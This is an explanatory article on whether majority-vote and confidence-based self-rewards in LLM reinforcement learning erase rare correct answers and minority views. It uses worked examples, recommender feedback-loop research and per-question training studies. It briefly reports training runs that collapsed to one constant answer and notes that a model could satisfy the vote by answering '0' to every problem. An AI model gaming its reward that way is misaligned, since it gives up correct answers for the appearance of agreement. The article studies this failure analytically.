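# Do frequency-based self-rewards erase long-tail knowledge and minority views?

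## How a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, and what "erase" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and then train further to answer questions well. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores usually depend on an outside check, such as the known solution to a maths problem. In the last few years, researchers have also tried to do without this check by asking the model the same question many times and rewarding the most common answer.

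Such a *frequency-based self-reward* rises with how often the model itself gives an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. It is appealing mostly because it avoids human labelling, which is expensive. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable labels become harder to get as models reach expert level. *Long-tail knowledge*, meaning facts that appear rarely in the training text, may survive in a model only as answers it seldom gives. A *minority view*, meaning a position that a smaller part of a population holds on a question with no agreed correct answer, is almost by definition in the same situation. Rewarding frequency could remove both, much as a recommender system that learns from its own recommendations can come to favour items that were already popular.

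### A distribution over answers

When asked what year a small-town bridge opened, a language model generates its answer one token at a time rather than looking up an entry. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the reply. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many different responses can end in the same year, so the probability of an *answer* is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that end in it. A *sample* is one answer drawn at random from this distribution.

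Reinforcement learning with a *gold reward* scores a response 1 if its final answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. It then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored above average and lowers the probability of the tokens in the rest. Because the probabilities must sum to one, whatever one answer gains the others lose, including answers the model did not sample.

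### One step of test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known frequency-based method is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL* as a way to train on unlabelled questions, including those of a test. For each question, the method draws K samples, extracts the final answer from each, and uses the most frequent answer as the label. The *majority-vote reward* is 1 for every sample that matches the label and 0 for every other sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the label as the answer *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1{ans(yᵢ) = *a*}, where yᵢ is the i-th response. The reward formula is otherwise the same as the gold reward, with the voted label in place of the known answer.

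"Majority" is used loosely here. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that a true majority rule requires more than half of the votes and otherwise produces no winner, whereas these methods choose the answer with the largest share, however small. An answer that appears in a fifth of the samples can become the label if no other answer appears as often.

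The rewards then pass through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO judges each response only against the other responses to the same question. It computes an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The update pushes the token's probability up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative. Clipping limits how much the algorithm gains from changing any token's probability by a large amount in one update. A penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, can also discourage the model from drifting far from a reference version.

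Zuo and colleagues drew 64 samples per question for the vote and used 32 of them for the update, which saves computation. The updated model then generates the samples for the next vote, so earlier votes influence later ones. In one run in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), this loop ended with the model answering "1" to nearly everything.

### Ten samples, worked through

Suppose the bridge opened in 1913. The model answers ten times: 1931 five times, 1913 three times, and 1921 and 1930 once each. The vote picks 1931. Five samples get a reward of 1 and five get 0, so the mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 under the formula that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out, which divides by the size of the group. (Code that divides by one less than the group size gives advantages of 0.95 in place of 1.)

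| Answer | Samples | Vote reward | Advantage under the vote | Advantage under the gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +1 | −0.65 |
| 1913 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −1 | +1.53 |
| 1921 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.65 |
| 1930 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.65 |

The vote makes 1931 more likely and every other answer less likely. A sample of the correct year, 1913, gets the same penalty as a sample of 1921. The gold reward would have made 1913 more likely and 1931 less likely, so the vote pushes eight of the ten samples in the wrong direction. It correctly penalizes only the two stray answers.

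How far does the distribution move? He and colleagues work out where one round of voting would lead if the reward stayed fixed and training ran to its optimum. With *p* as the winning answer's current probability and β as the strength of the KL penalty, the new probability is

*p*′ = *p* · e^(1/β) / (*p* · e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

If, for illustration, we treat the sample shares as the true probabilities and set β to 1, then the probability of 1931 rises from 50% to about 73%, while 1913 falls from 30% to 16% and the two strays together fall from 20% to 11%. The odds between 1913 and the strays stay at three to two, because the vote gives no information about which of the losing answers is right. Real penalties are much weaker. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, and at that value the formula gives the winner nearly all the probability. In practice, the shift is limited because each update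 moves the model only part of the way. A single GRPO step also may not preserve the three-to-two odds, since the correct answer, 1913, has three samples in the group and so receives three of the five downward pushes.

If nine of the ten samples had said 1931 and one had said 1913, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.3, each matching sample would get an advantage of +0.33, and the lone correct sample would get −3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all samples score alike. A minority answer is therefore penalized most when very few samples give it.

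An answer that appears in none of the samples is not directly rewarded or penalized. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from a group of 64 samples slightly more than half the time. Its probability can still fall in those rounds, because any increase in the most common answer's probability must be offset by decreases elsewhere. If all 64 samples agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

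### Counting votes and measuring confidence

Several other methods reward frequency directly. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) pairs a response giving the most-voted answer to each question with one giving the least-voted, and trains the model to prefer the first. Pairs with a wider gap in votes count for more. In the bridge example, the pair would be 1931 and one of the strays, with a weight of (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4. The correct answer, 1913, would not be in the pair, so that round would strengthen the wrong answer without directly penalizing the correct one.

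*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) replaces the all-or-nothing vote by grouping responses by meaning and rewarding each with its group's share of the samples. The ten responses would then each receive 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1. After the same GRPO normalisation, 1931 gets an advantage of +0.90, 1913 gets −0.38 and each stray answer gets −1.66. Training still makes the correct answer, 1913, less likely, but the push against it is weaker than under the plain vote.

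*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the plain vote but has the model write new questions itself, starting from 500 examples. It discards any question on which the samples agree too much or too little, partly to avoid groups with zero advantage.

Other methods reward confidence instead of counting answers. The simplest is entropy minimisation. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability evenly over many possible next tokens, and zero when one token has all of it. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the only reward and reports gains on maths and science benchmarks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues minimise entropy in ordinary fine-tuning, in reinforcement learning, and while the model is answering, when its weights stay fixed.

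Zhao and colleagues use a related quantity, self-certainty, in their method, Intuitor. It measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the tokens in a response. They use this average as the reward in GRPO, in place of a correctness check. They also ran the vote on the same data. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model started at 54.4% on the MATH500 benchmark and reached 63.6% with either gold rewards or the vote, and 61.2% with self-certainty. None of these runs trained on code generation, but self-certainty raised the score there from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the gold reward and the vote both lowered it slightly.

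The distinction matters for rare answers because a confidence reward could favour one of the three 1913 responses, if the model happened to write it with higher confidence than the others, whereas a vote reward could not. The two kinds of reward are harder to separate when a method rewards the probability of the entire response, since that probability is the long-run frequency of that exact text. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a third kind of reward, which favours responses whose intermediate steps already point to their own final answer. The method averages this score over responses that share an answer, so an answer gains nothing just from being common. According to He and colleagues, all rewards of these kinds end up sharpening the model's initial distribution. Even so, a finding about vote rewards has to be tested on confidence rewards before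 we can assume it holds for them.

### The first results, and released models

In their best-known case, reported in April 2025, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, on the test questions without the answers. Its average accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, although most of the other models they tried on it improved by one to five points.

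*Pass@k* is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct, and *majority@k* is the share for which the most frequent of k answers is correct. The bridge question, with its ten samples, counts as a success for pass@10 and a failure for majority@10. Zuo and colleagues found that training on votes can lift single-sample accuracy above the starting model's majority@k, which is surprising because the votes are the only training signal. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with average accuracy more than 20 points above its initial majority@16. They attribute this to the votes improving as the model does.

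All of this research used open models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *MS-TTRL* (October 2026) observes that answer frequency remains central to most methods of this type. For released models, He and colleagues instead attribute the reasoning results of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 to large-scale reinforcement learning with labelled answers. Laboratories publish only part of their training recipes, so this does not rule out private use of vote rewards. But on present evidence, a commercial chatbot's failure on an obscure fact is no sign that a vote removed the fact.

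### Three meanings of "erase"

Say that after training the model no longer answers 1913. That could describe three quite different states of affairs.

In the mildest sense, the correct answer is no longer the most common one but is otherwise intact. Majority@k detects this. In the bridge example, 1913 was never the most common answer, so the vote did not erase it in this sense and only widened the gap between it and the leading answer.

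The loss is more serious when the answer stops appearing in any practical number of samples. An answer with probability *p* appears at least once in k samples with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. At 30%, ten samples include it 97% of the time. At 16%, the probability of 1913 after the illustrative update, they include it 83% of the time. At one in a thousand, even 64 samples include it only about 6% of the time, so most users are unlikely to see it. This is a loss of *accessibility*, which is how often a correct answer appears in a fixed number of samples. Pass@k at large k is the natural measure.

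The two measures can move separately. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning with a trained reward model raised majority@k but left pass@k unchanged, so the training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models much more likely to give a correct answer within up to 64 tries, though the advantage narrowed towards 256. The training had moved facts out of the low-probability tail, and rewarding wrong answers could presumably push correct ones into it.

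The most serious meaning of "erase" is that the information is no longer in the model's weights. No amount of sampling can establish this. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models. They also trained a simple classifier that used the models' internal activations to judge candidate answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

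*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The model is given the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and checked on whether it can supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could do so for 95–98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of facts when asked ordinary questions.

Even training meant to remove specific information, called *unlearning*, tends not to remove it fully. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested such methods on knowledge from pretraining and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every one that left the model's other abilities largely intact. None of these three studies trained a model on votes, but given their results, anyone who claims a fact is gone needs more evidence than the model's failure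 to produce it.

### Why an opinion needs a different test

A factual question has a correct answer. If a bridge opened in 1913, a model should ideally give that year every time. *Collapse*, the concentration of nearly all of a model's probability on one answer, is harmful only when that answer is wrong. The test for facts is therefore whether the model can still produce the correct answer and how many samples that takes.

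When 60% of a population favours one policy and 40% another, erasure cannot mean losing first place, because the minority view never held it. Pass@k does not apply because there is no correct answer, and a model that always gives the 60% view would get a perfect majority@k score. It is more useful to compare the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of views in the population, which would show that this model has dropped the view held by 40% of people. *MS-TTRL* addresses a closely related problem, questions with several valid answers, where a method has to estimate which answers are right and also preserve more than one of them.

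Opinions are also harder to put to a vote. He et al. note that voting needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which mathematics has and many general tasks lack. Answers to a multiple-choice survey question are also easy to match, but essays on immigration would first have to be sorted by meaning. A model may also stop volunteering a minority view but still be able to explain it well when a user asks for it by name, so a fair test has to include both open questions and requests for the specific view.

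## What recommender feedback loops do to rare items

The worry about self-rewarded training resembles one that researchers have studied for much longer in recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, songs or products a website shows each visitor. Most recommenders learn from what people clicked, bought or rated, which depends on what the system showed them earlier. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, divide this cycle into three stages: the site collects data from its users, a model learns from the data, and the model's recommendations influence what users do next. If an obscure film gets no clicks, the click data look the same whether people saw it and passed it over or the system never showed it to them.

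*Popularity bias* is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Some of this bias exists before a feedback loop begins, because a few popular items supply most of the training data. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, describe how the loop could add to it: popular items get more exposure and so more clicks, and the next version of the system trains on data that favour them even more.

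### What the simulations found

Few researchers can repeatedly retrain a real shop's recommender, so much of the evidence comes from simulations. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started from MovieLens 1M, which contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each round, they trained a recommender on 80% of the data and produced a list of films for every user. Each simulated user then picked a film from the list, favoring films near the top. They estimated a rating for that film from past averages plus random noise, added it to the data, and started the next round.

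Mansoury and colleagues ran 20 rounds with each of three algorithms. One finds users with similar ratings, another (Bayesian personalised ranking, or BPR) learns to rank films for each user, and the third shows everyone the most popular films they have not yet seen. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three, most steeply under BPR. The share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one person's list fell, again most clearly under BPR. The paper presents both changes as curves without percentages, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

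They also derive the effect algebraically. Suppose the recommended films are more popular than the films in the data by an average of θ. Adding K new choices to D existing ratings raises the average popularity of the data by Kθ/(D + K). If each of the 6,040 users adds one film to the million ratings, the average rises by about 0.6% of θ per round. Each increase is small, but the average keeps rising as long as θ stays positive, which the derivation assumes.

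The loop moved women's recorded preferences further from their starting point than men's. Women were 28% of the users and supplied a quarter of the ratings. Their recorded preferences moved towards the original average of the whole population, which men's ratings dominated. The simulation could change only the system's record of women's tastes, not the tastes themselves. This is probably the recommender result closest to the loss of a minority view.

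Unlike the simulated users in that study, who chose by list position alone, the 100 in Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) had tastes of their own. They weighed an item's rank against a fairly accurate idea of how much they would enjoy it. When the researchers trained a recommender once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would produce. When they retrained it every round, all four realistic algorithms left users more alike than ideal recommendations would, with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices became most similar to someone else's.

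More recent work has found that the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the algorithm. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people to simulate 24 months of shopping, with monthly retraining. They varied how often shoppers followed the recommendations, from never to always. When shoppers always followed them, the results differed between algorithms. Under LightGCN, which uses the network linking shoppers to products, the diversity of total purchases fell by 28% and the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by 110%. Under NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate system they tested, the overlap fell by a third and total diversity was about the same as it would have been without recommendations.

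LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular product categories when simulated shoppers always followed its recommendations. Categories ranked 21st and below kept their past sales but gained no new ones. They remained in the catalogue, but no shopper would come across them again.

### What happened with real users

A recommender can broaden what each person consumes and still concentrate total demand. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give an example with four users and four items (A, B, C and D). At first, each user consumes a different item. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B, so each user consumes two items instead of one, but no one consumes C or D. Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) had already shown that this combination was possible, and Barlacchi and colleagues found it under nearly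 all their algorithms.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) lists eight earlier studies. Four found that recommenders make sales more diverse, two found the opposite, and two found that the effect depends on the algorithm. The paper then reports a two-week experiment, run in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with 1,138,238 users. The retailer randomly assigned some visitors to see "people who purchased this item also purchased" recommendations, others to see a version based on views, and the rest to see none.

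Total sales became more concentrated under both kinds of recommendation. The best-selling subcategory took 2.2% of purchases without recommendations and 5.6% with purchase-based ones, while the share of the top five rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. The variety of each person's purchases did not change consistently, but most buyers bought only one item, so there was little variety to measure. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that people did explore, but that similar people explored the same products.

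Niche products also sold more in absolute terms. Purchases per buyer rose by 5% with purchase-based recommendations, and some of the increase went to unpopular items. Those items lost market share only because popular ones gained more. The system recomputed its recommendations every three days, so the feedback loop ran only four or five times. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of years of retraining.

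Holtz and colleagues got the opposite result in a 2019 Spotify experiment with 852,937 users who had never streamed a podcast there. One group saw podcasts chosen to fit their music listening, and the other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. They report that personalisation raised streaming by 28.90%, lowered the diversity of each person's streams by 11.51%, and raised diversity across all users by 5.96%.

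The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. The retailer compared recommendations with none, whereas Spotify compared personal recommendations with a popularity chart, which was already steering the comparison group towards the same few podcasts. Spotify also kept both sets of recommendations fixed throughout the experiment, so listeners' choices could not feed back into them. Holtz and colleagues point to differences in the algorithm, setting and diversity measure.

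An older experiment isolates popularity feedback better than either, because it had no recommender, only information about what other people had chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, randomly assigned 14,341 participants to choose unfamiliar songs either independently or under social influence. They found that stronger social influence made success both more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still set some limits, since the best songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits, but for songs in between almost anything could happen.

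### When feedback is strong enough to matter

An urn model helps explain why some loops leave rare items alone and others wipe them out. The urn holds one ball for every past click, with seven for a hit song and three for a niche song. We draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same kind to represent a new click.

The niche song's chance of the next click is then 30%, the same as its share of past clicks. With probability 0.3 its share becomes 4/11, and with probability 0.7 it becomes 3/11. Its expected share is 0.3 × 4/11 + 0.7 × 3/11 = 0.3. The same calculation works at every later step, so the expected share stays at 30%.

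Individual runs still vary, because chance differences in early clicks affect later ones. The niche song's long-run share of clicks is more than half in about 9% of runs and less than a tenth in about 5%. So even feedback that is neutral on average can make an item rare by chance.

Suppose instead that an item's chance of the next click is proportional to the *square* of its past clicks, as it might be if a website put the leading item at the top of the page. The niche song's chance falls to 9/(9 + 49), or 15.5%, about half its share. With the square root, its chance rises to 39.6%. The table projects the results of each rule over time, treating clicks as a smooth flow to exclude luck.

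| An item's chance of the next click is proportional to | Niche song's chance at the start | Its share at 100 total clicks | Its share at 1,000 total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of its past clicks | 39.6% | 44% | 48% |
| Its past clicks | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The square of its past clicks | 15.5% | 5% | 0.5% |

Under the squared rule, the niche song's total levels off at just over five clicks. When clicks arrive one at a time, one song eventually gets every new click. Chance determines which song that is, and occasionally it is the niche song. This fits the Music Lab experiment by Salganik and colleagues, in which stronger influence made outcomes both more unequal and less predictable.

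A majority vote favors the leading answer much more strongly than squaring does. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, the second wins a vote of nine samples about 10% of the time. It wins a vote of 65 samples, roughly the number Zuo and colleagues used, less than 0.1% of the time. The more samples the method draws, the more reliably it rewards the model's most common answer.

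### From clicks to votes

The two loops match step by step:

| Recommender | Training on majority votes |
|---|---|
| The catalogue holds many items | The model can give many answers to a question |
| The system shows some items to users | The model draws a group of samples |
| Users click on some of the items | The samples vote for a label |
| The system retrains on the clicks | The update makes the winning answer more likely |
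| Popular items appear in more lists | The winning answer appears in more samples |

In the bridge example, one round of the idealised update raised the wrong year, 1931, from 50% to 73%. If each round starts from the previous round's model, 1931 reaches 88% after two rounds and over 99% after five. By then, the correct year, 1913, has fallen from 30% to 0.4%, and ten samples would include it only about 4% of the time. Real updates are smaller and noisier, but the rare answer's share shrinks just as the niche song's does under the squared rule.

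The comparison is imperfect, mainly because users bring information from outside the system. They hear about a film from a friend or search for it by name. Suppose that a fifth of all clicks come from people who already know what they want, and that 30% of them want the niche song. Under the squared rule, the song's share then settles at about 6% instead of falling towards zero. Under the proportional rule, the outside clicks eventually bring its share to 30%, even if it started far lower.

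Training on a model's own votes brings in no outside information, so nothing can correct a mistaken majority. The simulated users in the study by Mansoury and colleagues followed the recommendation list and had no tastes of their own, so the simulation resembles self-rewarded training more closely than a real shop does. Results from real shops therefore probably underestimate the danger of self-rewarded training.

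The retailer's niche products could also sell more while losing market share, because total sales grew. A rare answer can't offset lost share this way, because its probability is its share of a fixed total.

A majority vote also leaves little room for personalisation, because it picks one winner for each question, whoever is asking. Spotify's recommender, by contrast, increased the variety across all users by sending different people to different podcasts. The lack of personalisation is a serious limitation for opinions, since a personalised system can serve many minorities even if it gives each user a narrow selection.

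The effects of other differences are harder to judge. Items in a catalogue are separate entries, whereas a model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one answer can change others for better or worse. The starting point may differ too. When Lichtenberg and colleagues used a language model to recommend films, it showed less popularity bias than traditional recommenders, even without instructions to avoid it and despite its training on so much text about famous titles. They did not train the model on its own recommendations, so their result applies only to the start of a loop.

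A training run also ends, while a shop may keep retraining its recommender for as long as it stays open. Developers can limit the loop by stopping early or going back to an older copy of the model. If they release the trained model, however, the change remains in its weights. On Spotify, by contrast, the effects of personalisation faded quickly after the experiment because listeners could return to their old habits.

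If everyone watches the same ten films, people with unusual tastes lose out, but a model that collapses onto a correct answer harms nobody. The update that took 1931 to 99% would have done the same for 1913 if 1913 had been the leading answer. Recommender research gives good reason to expect repeated feedback to magnify an early lead, but it doesn't measure how often the leading answer is wrong.

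### Correcting for exposure

Recommender researchers have a standard correction for part of the problem, *inverse propensity weighting*. An item's propensity is the probability that the data include a user's response to it. The method divides each observation by its propensity, so that responses to rarely shown items count for more. To estimate how well a recommender predicts people's ratings, for example, Chen and colleagues give the formula

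estimated error = (1 / number of user–item pairs) × Σ (error on an observed pair / propensity of that pair)

A pair with a propensity of 10% appears in the data a tenth of the time but counts ten times as much when it does, so on average it contributes as much as it would if every response were known.

Suppose a site has 1,000 users and shows a blockbuster to 900 of them and a niche film to 100. If 40% of those shown the blockbuster click on it and 60% of those shown the niche film do, the blockbuster gets 360 clicks and the niche film gets 60. By raw clicks, the blockbuster is six times as popular. Weighting divides each film's clicks by the share of users who saw it, which gives 360/0.9 = 400 for the blockbuster and 60/0.1 = 600 for the niche film, putting the niche film ahead. If the site chose at random who saw which film, these are good estimates of how many users would click on each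 if everyone saw both.

The method's two main weaknesses, according to Chen and colleagues, are that it needs accurate propensities and that its estimates can vary a great deal. If the site wrongly believed it had shown the niche film to 20% of users, the estimate would drop from 600 to 300. If it had shown the film to only ten people, each click would count as a hundred, so one person's mood could change the result substantially. If nobody had seen the film, the method would have no clicks to weight.

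Sites can avoid that last problem by showing some items at random. Chen and colleagues call this a straightforward and effective way to break the loop, but say it worsens the user's experience and costs the site money. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting made users' choices less alike and more enjoyable in their simulation with repeated retraining.

In this example, applying the same correction to a majority vote would tie the rare answers with the common ones. An answer's propensity is the probability that the model samples it. We can take this to be 50% for 1931, 30% for 1913 and 10% for each of the two stray years. Dividing each answer's votes by its propensity gives 5/0.5, 3/0.3, 1/0.1 and 1/0.1, which all equal 10.

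The weighting has removed the advantage of 1931, but it has also removed every other difference between the answers, so the correct year now ties with the two strays. The weighting worked for films because showing a film and clicking on it are separate events, and the click reveals something about the user. In a self-vote, an answer receives a vote by being sampled, so correcting for how often the model produces it leaves no information. Scaling by inverse probability can therefore help a language model find the correct answer only if the reward also contains some outside evidence of which answers are right.

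## The case that majority rewards silence rare correct answers

A model that gives the right answer in three samples out of ten has some knowledge of it, and a majority vote penalizes the model for using it. Researchers who think these rewards silence rare correct answers also argue that each lost vote makes the correct answer less likely to win the next one, and that the mistake can't be detected from the model's own answers.

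*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames the problem as a loss of information. In the bridge example, five samples gave 1931, three gave 1913, and two gave other years, one each. Majority voting rewards the 1931 samples with one and the rest with zero. The rewards would be the same if the other five samples had each given a different year, so they don't show whether 1913 got three votes or one. The paper proves that a vote reward can't carry more information about correctness than the responses do. This is also true of the gold reward, so the theorem alone doesn't show that anything is lost. The paper also makes a simpler and more persuasive point, that on hard problems the correct answer is often not the most frequent one, because the samples can share a systematic error.

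### Why a wrong lead grows

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) analyses what such votes do over time. Its method has two models vote on each other's answers, but the paper first analyses a single model voting on its own. It simplifies the problem to one question with two possible answers, where the model gives the correct answer with probability *p* and the wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. The model draws an odd number of samples, K, of which C are correct.

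If more than half the samples are correct, the vote rewards the correct ones. Otherwise it rewards the wrong ones. After GRPO's normalisation, the result is a push of size √(C(K − C))/K on the log-odds of the correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The push is upward if the correct answer wins, downward if it loses, and zero if all the samples agree. Averaged over every group the model might draw, the rate of change is

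d*p*/d*t* = η · *p*(1 − *p*) · E[sign(C − K/2) · √(C(K − C))/K]

where η is the learning rate and E stands for the average. With three samples there are only four cases:

| Correct samples out of three | Push on the log-odds | Probability if *p* = 0.4 | Probability if *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21.6% | 6.4% |
| 1 | −0.47 | 43.2% | 28.8% |
| 2 | +0.47 | 28.8% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 6.4% | 21.6% |
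| Average push | | −0.068 | +0.068 |

The average push is √2 · *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. With a learning rate of 1, an average step would lower a correct answer's probability from 40% to about 38.4%, or raise it from 60% to about 61.6%.

The same is true for any larger odd number of samples. A vote won by *c* to K − *c* moves *p* as far up as a vote lost by the same margin moves it down, so *p* tends to rise when the win is more likely than the loss. The win is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*c* − K) times as likely as the loss, and this ratio is above 1 only when *p* is above one half. The probability of a correct answer therefore heads towards 100% if it starts above one half and towards zero if it starts below.

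Drawing more samples speeds this up. At *p* = 0.4, the average downward push is about six times as strong with 65 samples as with three.

The derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and it assumes that training on one question doesn't affect the others. It also combines all wrong answers into one, and this simplification matters more for rare knowledge. In a real vote, a correct answer with 30% of the samples loses to a single wrong answer with 50% but beats seven wrong answers with 10% each. The threshold of one half is therefore right only when the model's wrong samples all give the same answer.

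The equation also predicts that the correct answer declines slowly at the end. When its probability is down to 1%, about 97% of three-sample groups contain only the wrong answer, and those groups cause no update. The correct answer becomes less accessible, but its probability never reaches zero, and the derivation gives no reason to think that the fact has left the weights.

### More samples make a wrong label more certain

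Drawing more samples doesn't always fix bad labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) separates errors caused by chance, where the sampled vote differs from the model's most probable answer, from errors caused by bias, where that most probable answer is itself wrong.

The paper shows that, with two possible answers, the chance that a majority of *m* samples gives the model's less likely answer is at most exp(−2*m*(*p* − ½)²), where *p* is the probability of the more likely answer. This chance shrinks quickly as *m* grows. Extra samples don't reduce bias, though. If the model favors a wrong answer, they make that answer win more reliably.

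The level of agreement among the model's samples also doesn't reveal which questions are biased. When the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on the AIME 2025 problems, agreement within each group of samples rose towards 100% while the accuracy of the labels stayed close to zero, and the run ended in collapse. The reward doesn't discourage this. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy the vote by answering "0" to every maths problem.

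### Following each question through training

An average score can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on six questions out of ten and 40% of the time on the other four, for an average of 58%. If training followed the two-answer equation to its limit, accuracy would rise to 100% on the first six questions and fall to zero on the other four. The average would still rise to 60%.

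Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tracked questions one by one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on four sets of maths problems, with the same number of samples per question as Zuo and colleagues. For each question, they compared the share of correct responses early in training (the mean of the first three checkpoints) with the share at the end (the mean of the last five). They then sorted the questions into six categories, of which four matter most here:

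- *Stable Always Right*: at least 70% correct early on and at least 60% at the end.
- *Degraded*: at least 50% correct early on, followed by a fall of more than 20 points.
- *Learned*: below 15% early on and at least 50% at the end.
- *Always Wrong*: below 15% early on and below 50% at the end.

The other two categories cover questions that started in between, one for those that declined and the other for those that did not. Lin and colleagues report that across the three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 44.5% of questions were Stable Always Right, 21.6% were Degraded and 0.7% were Learned, or about 31 Degraded questions for each Learned one.

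The results vary widely between models and benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Degraded | Learned | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 12.0% | 1.2% | 20.6% → 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 1.2% | 0.0% | 43.6% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

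Majority rewards did almost no damage to Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its strong start. 74.4% of its MATH-500 questions were already Stable Always Right, so most votes reinforced correct answers. Llama could solve almost nothing on AIME 2025, so it had little to lose there. The damage was worst between these extremes, where a model is good enough to produce a plausible wrong answer repeatedly but not good enough to produce the correct answer more often.

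### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues call the early stretch of training, when a correct answer can still win some votes, the *extinction window*. On the MATH-500 questions that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none by the last third of training. They found that questions rarely recovered once a wrong answer had taken over, as the two-answer equation predicts for a correct answer that has fallen below one half.

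They track the window with the *flip rate*, which is how often the winning answer changes from one training step to the next. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Suppose six successive votes on the bridge question went to 1931, 1913, 1931, 1931, 1913 and 1931. The winner changed at four of the five steps, so the flip rate is 80%. If 1931 then won every vote, the rate would fall to zero.

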